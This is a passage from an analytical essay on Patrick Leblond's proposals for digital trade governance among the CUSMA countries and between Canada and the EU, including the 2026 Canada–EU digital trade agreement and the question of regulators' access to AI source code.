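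His best argument for the council concerns platforms. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields them from liability for what users post, and Article 19.17 of CUSMA gives similar protection across borders. If all three countries decided to make platforms liable, Facebook could still rely on Article 19.17 by serving American users from Canada or Mexico, and Canadian and Mexican users from the United States. The three governments would have to remove the article together when they reviewed the agreement.

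That review has now begun, and its first outcome does not favour closer integration. Kati Suominen reports in *Trade in AI*, written for the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, that the United States declined on 1 July 2026 to extend CUSMA to 2042. The agreement stays in force until 2036 with a review every year, so the three governments will have regular chances to change the digital chapter. But a permanent council looks much less likely than it did in 2022.

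### A strategy for Canada

Later in 2022, Leblond argued in *A Digital Trade Strategy for Canada* that Canada's digital trade was too small for its economy and too dependent on the United States. Canada had about 1% of the world's online sales to consumers in 2019. The Business Council of Canada sponsored the report.

The report also contains a figure that makes an estimate in Leblond's Brookings essay look high. Statistics Canada put Canada's digitally ordered imports from the whole world at only C$52 billion in 2019, whereas the essay had suggested that such trade within North America might be worth as much as $250 billion a year. Leblond took about $10 trillion in online sales, assumed that 10% crossed a border, and assigned a quarter of that to trade among the three countries. The 10% is the weak assumption, because most online sales are between businesses and nobody had data on how many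 of those were international.

The strategy has three pillars:

- **Infrastructure.** Businesses need fast internet and cheap ways to pay. Federal programmes had set aside about $8 billion for rural connections, but had reported spending only 11% of it.
- **Capacity.** Companies need to adopt digital technology, and workers need the skills to use it. In 2019, fewer than 3% of Canadian businesses used AI. Leblond welcomed a $4 billion federal programme of grants and loans for smaller firms, but doubted that the sums on offer to each firm were large enough to change what they did.
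- **Fewer barriers abroad.** Canada should work to remove the regulations that keep its companies out of foreign digital markets.

He wanted a permanent Canadian Digital Policy Council to run the strategy and report on it every year, partly so that the government would not let it lapse.

Under the third pillar, he again called for common standards. He wanted Canada to help write new ones rather than adopt the EU's, because Canada would have no say over European rules and they might not suit its economy. He also cited an estimate that the GDPR had reduced companies' profits by 8% on average. Ideally, he thought, the EU and the United States would together create his standard-setting body, which he now called the International Digital Standards Board. He expected this to take years, so in the meantime he wanted Canada to join the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Chile, New Zealand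 and Singapore, and to push for a new American-led forum to make its privacy rules compatible with the GDPR.

More urgently, Leblond called it "imperative" for Bill C-27 to become law that autumn. The European Commission was about to review Canada's GDPR adequacy, and privacy experts expected Canada's privacy law, passed in 2000, to fall short. The bill combined new privacy rules with an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which he mentioned only as an addition to an earlier privacy bill. He supported the bill to preserve adequacy, so his support is not evidence that he favoured the AI act.

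The deadline was less strict than he thought. The Commission renewed Canada's status in January 2024, although Parliament had not passed the bill. That November, Fay (2024) wrote in *To Unleash the True Value of Data, We Need Better Governance* that the bill seemed no closer to passing, even though committees had received more than 100 witnesses and briefs. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

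### After the American reversal

Leblond's plan for a transatlantic board depended on the American government wanting common rules. On 25 October 2023 the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) dropped its support at the WTO for proposals to protect free data flows and source code. It wanted to leave room for domestic debate about how to regulate technology.

In *After USTR's move, global governance of digital trade is fraught with unknowns*, Leblond noted the irony that the USTR's decision made a WTO agreement more likely, by ending a deadlock between the United States and China, but also meant the agreement would do little for digital trade. The 2024 WTO text, which has no obligations on data flows, fits this prediction. Leblond was still a CIGI senior fellow in late 2023, according to the author notes to this article and the Brookings essay.

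He saw two possible futures. In the first, countries would keep signing overlapping digital trade agreements, which the trade specialist Stephanie Honey had called a "digital noodle bowl". Businesses would be unable to keep up with the rules, and governments would ignore binding rules to preserve their freedom to regulate. Leblond thought this was already happening. Barriers to digital trade were growing, but no government had yet brought a dispute under such an agreement's binding rules. In the second future, countries would create the standards board and trade freely within a single digital area.

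Leblond suggested that the American reversal could even help bring about the second if Washington then adopted domestic rules similar to its partners'. He said this would require the Democrats at least to keep the White House and gain ground in Congress in 2024. Donald Trump won the presidency, so that condition was not met.

In November 2024 Leblond published an essay on trade agreements and data governance in a CIGI collection that Fay edited. In 2025 he cited it to support the idea that a well-designed agreement between Canada and the EU could grow into a single data area. Fay concluded from the collection, much as Leblond had in 2021, that trade agreements leave too much room for interpretation and that countries may need new international institutions.

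### Starting with Europe

In the summer of 2025 the Canadian government asked the public for views on a possible digital trade agreement with the EU. Leblond and Mark Camilleri submitted a brief in favour. Camilleri is president of the Canada EU Trade and Investment Association, and Leblond sits on its advisory board. They disclose both roles, but they have a stake in closer trade with Europe, and their brief gives much more space to the benefits of an agreement than to its drawbacks.

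They proposed that the agreement start a single data area, which other like-minded countries could join later. If enough countries joined, they would need fewer separate agreements with each other, and the noodle bowl would shrink.

Leblond and Camilleri wanted a ban on "unjustified" data localization, compatible ways of transferring data, strong encryption, and due process when governments seek access to data. They also recommended common rules on consumers' rights and a joint response to cyberattacks. Their most concrete idea was a common certification process for cybersecurity products, so that a Canadian firm would not have to pass separate tests at home and in Europe. They also proposed extra help with training and internet access for small companies, Indigenous communities and rural areas.

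Joint committees would oversee all this. They would meet regularly, perhaps every quarter, to remove barriers and develop standards, and would publish an annual report.

The brief leaves two of Leblond's earlier concerns unresolved. A dispute panel might have to decide what counts as legitimate under a ban on "unjustified" localization, as under the CPTPP and CUSMA, unless the committees agree on standards that settle it. The brief also does not mention the International Digital Standards Board, and the committees would lack that board's power to suspend or expel members that break the rules.

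The other concern is Canada's influence. In 2022 Leblond objected to importing European rules because Canada would have no say in them. In 2025 he and Camilleri wrote that Canada needed to move towards "greater alignment with the EU" for the agreement to succeed. They may have hoped the committees would give Canada a say, but they did not explain how Canada would persuade a much larger partner to change its standards.

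### Legislate first, or negotiate first?

Barry Appleton, a trade lawyer and fellow at the Balsillie School of International Affairs, drew the opposite conclusion about what Canada should do, though he was not replying to Leblond. In *Code Before Clause*, Appleton (2025) called on the government to suspend the talks until it had passed its own digital laws and built the institutions to enforce them.

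Appleton worried most about unequal bargaining power. The EU already had the GDPR, the AI Act and two major laws on digital platforms and markets, while Canada had no AI act and no law on online harms. An agreement might therefore fill the gaps with European rules, which a later Canadian government would find hard to undo. CUSMA already limited what Canada could do, and he warned that a second set of commitments would create a "double lock-in". Canada had abandoned a modest 3% tax on large digital companies under American pressure, so he doubted that it could defend a right to audit algorithms.

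As an alternative, he proposes that Canada begin with temporary data localization rules for sensitive sectors and a task force on AI oversight. It would then pass new laws, then create new agencies, and only after that sign binding digital trade commitments. The timetable is about two years.

This is optimistic, because Canadian governments introduced privacy bills in 2020 and 2022 and passed neither. A promise to legislate first could therefore delay an agreement for much longer. The temporary localization rules might also breach CUSMA if they applied to private companies' own data. But Appleton has a strong point on the substance, close to the one Leblond made in 2022 about importing rules Canada did not help write.

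Appleton and Leblond also differ less on content than on timing. If Canada did negotiate, Appleton wanted the EU to recognize Canadian standards as equivalent to its own and to let Canada revise them later. Leblond had already accepted equivalent standards as an alternative to identical ones. They disagree mainly about when Canada would have more influence over the terms.

The government chose not to wait. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* (2026), Canada and the EU launched negotiations on 5 March 2026 and announced their conclusion on 30 October. The agreement is the first stand-alone digital trade agreement Canada has concluded.

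The agreement is not yet in force. According to the European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026), the text still needs legal review and translation into every EU language before it goes to the Council and the European Parliament. The Commission does not list votes in national parliaments among the next steps. If none are needed, the agreement will avoid the main obstacle that has held up CETA.

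The two sides have not published the text, but Geist (2026), in *Canada's First Digital Trade Agreement*, thinks it will probably follow the EU's agreement with Singapore, which protects data flows, bans data localization requirements and restricts forced disclosure of source code. That agreement does not cover government-held data. The EU also told its negotiators not to bargain over its rules on personal data.

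If Geist is right, the agreement will fall well short of a single data area. Canada and the EU would promise to let data flow, but each would keep its own privacy law, and Canadian companies would still depend on GDPR adequacy to receive personal data easily. Appleton's fear that Canada would adopt European rules wholesale also looks exaggerated so far. Global Affairs Canada says the agreement preserves Canada's ability to regulate privacy, culture, cybersecurity and public-sector data, though how much room it leaves will be clear only from the text.

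### What he says about AI

In these works, Leblond treats AI as one of several technologies that businesses use and that trade rules affect. None of them is mainly about AI, and he does not discuss catastrophic risk or alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. *Trade in AI* does focus on AI, but Suominen wrote it.

In 2022 Leblond's interest in AI was mostly economic. He wanted the three CUSMA countries to coordinate how they developed and regulated AI, blockchain and quantum computing, to avoid duplicating each other's work or competing through protectionist subsidies. The North American Digital Trade Council would have led this cooperation. His strategy for Canada also listed AI among the areas where countries needed common technical and regulatory standards.

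The 2025 brief is more specific, especially about source code. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan, and a regulator suspects that the system discriminates. The regulator may need to see how it works, but trade agreements such as the CPTPP and CUSMA restrict governments' power to demand source code, to protect companies' intellectual property. Leblond and Camilleri accepted that protection as the general rule but wanted exceptions where access serves the public interest, as in cases of discrimination, fraud or harm. They wanted the agreement to define these exceptions in advance and provide legal oversight to prevent abuse. They thought access was especially important in health, finance and transport.

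This is a sensible compromise, but it may add less to existing rules than it seems to. CUSMA's Article 19.16 already lets regulators and courts demand source code for a specific investigation, subject to safeguards. The harder question is whether regulators should be able to inspect systems routinely, before anyone has evidence of harm. Leblond and Camilleri wanted exceptions for "narrowly defined" cases, which suggests they would not allow this. Appleton would, since he wanted a law requiring audits of AI systems that affect Canadians.

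A regulator would also need more than source code. How a modern AI system behaves depends heavily on numerical values it learned from its training data, and these values do not appear in the code that programmers wrote. To find out whether the bank's system discriminates, a regulator might learn more by testing it on many similar applications or examining the training data. The brief refers to access to "algorithmic logic" as well as code, but does not discuss tests or training data in this context.

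It does cover text and data mining, the use of software to copy and analyse large collections of material, which developers rely on to train AI systems. Leblond and Camilleri suggested that Canada and the EU consider looser rules for academic and non-commercial mining, as long as these remained compatible with copyright law. They wanted commercial mining to be regulated carefully to protect consumers, privacy, competition and intellectual property.

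The line between research and commercial use is hard to draw. A university might train a model for research and later license it to a company, or a company might fund the research. The brief does not say whether the looser rules would still apply in these cases.

Leblond and Camilleri recommended that Canada and the EU work together on AI governance so that "shared values and standards" guide innovation. They did not name the standards or propose a separate institution for AI. They called Canada's position "particularly challenging" because the EU has the AI Act, while the United States returned to a free-market approach under the second Trump administration. If Canada adopted rules like the EU's, companies operating in Canada could face heavier obligations than in the United States, Canada's largest market. Looser rules could make cooperation with Europe harder. Leblond and Camilleri did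 not say which approach Canada should favour. Their call for closer alignment with the EU appears in a passage about privacy and the GDPR, so it is not an endorsement of the AI Act.
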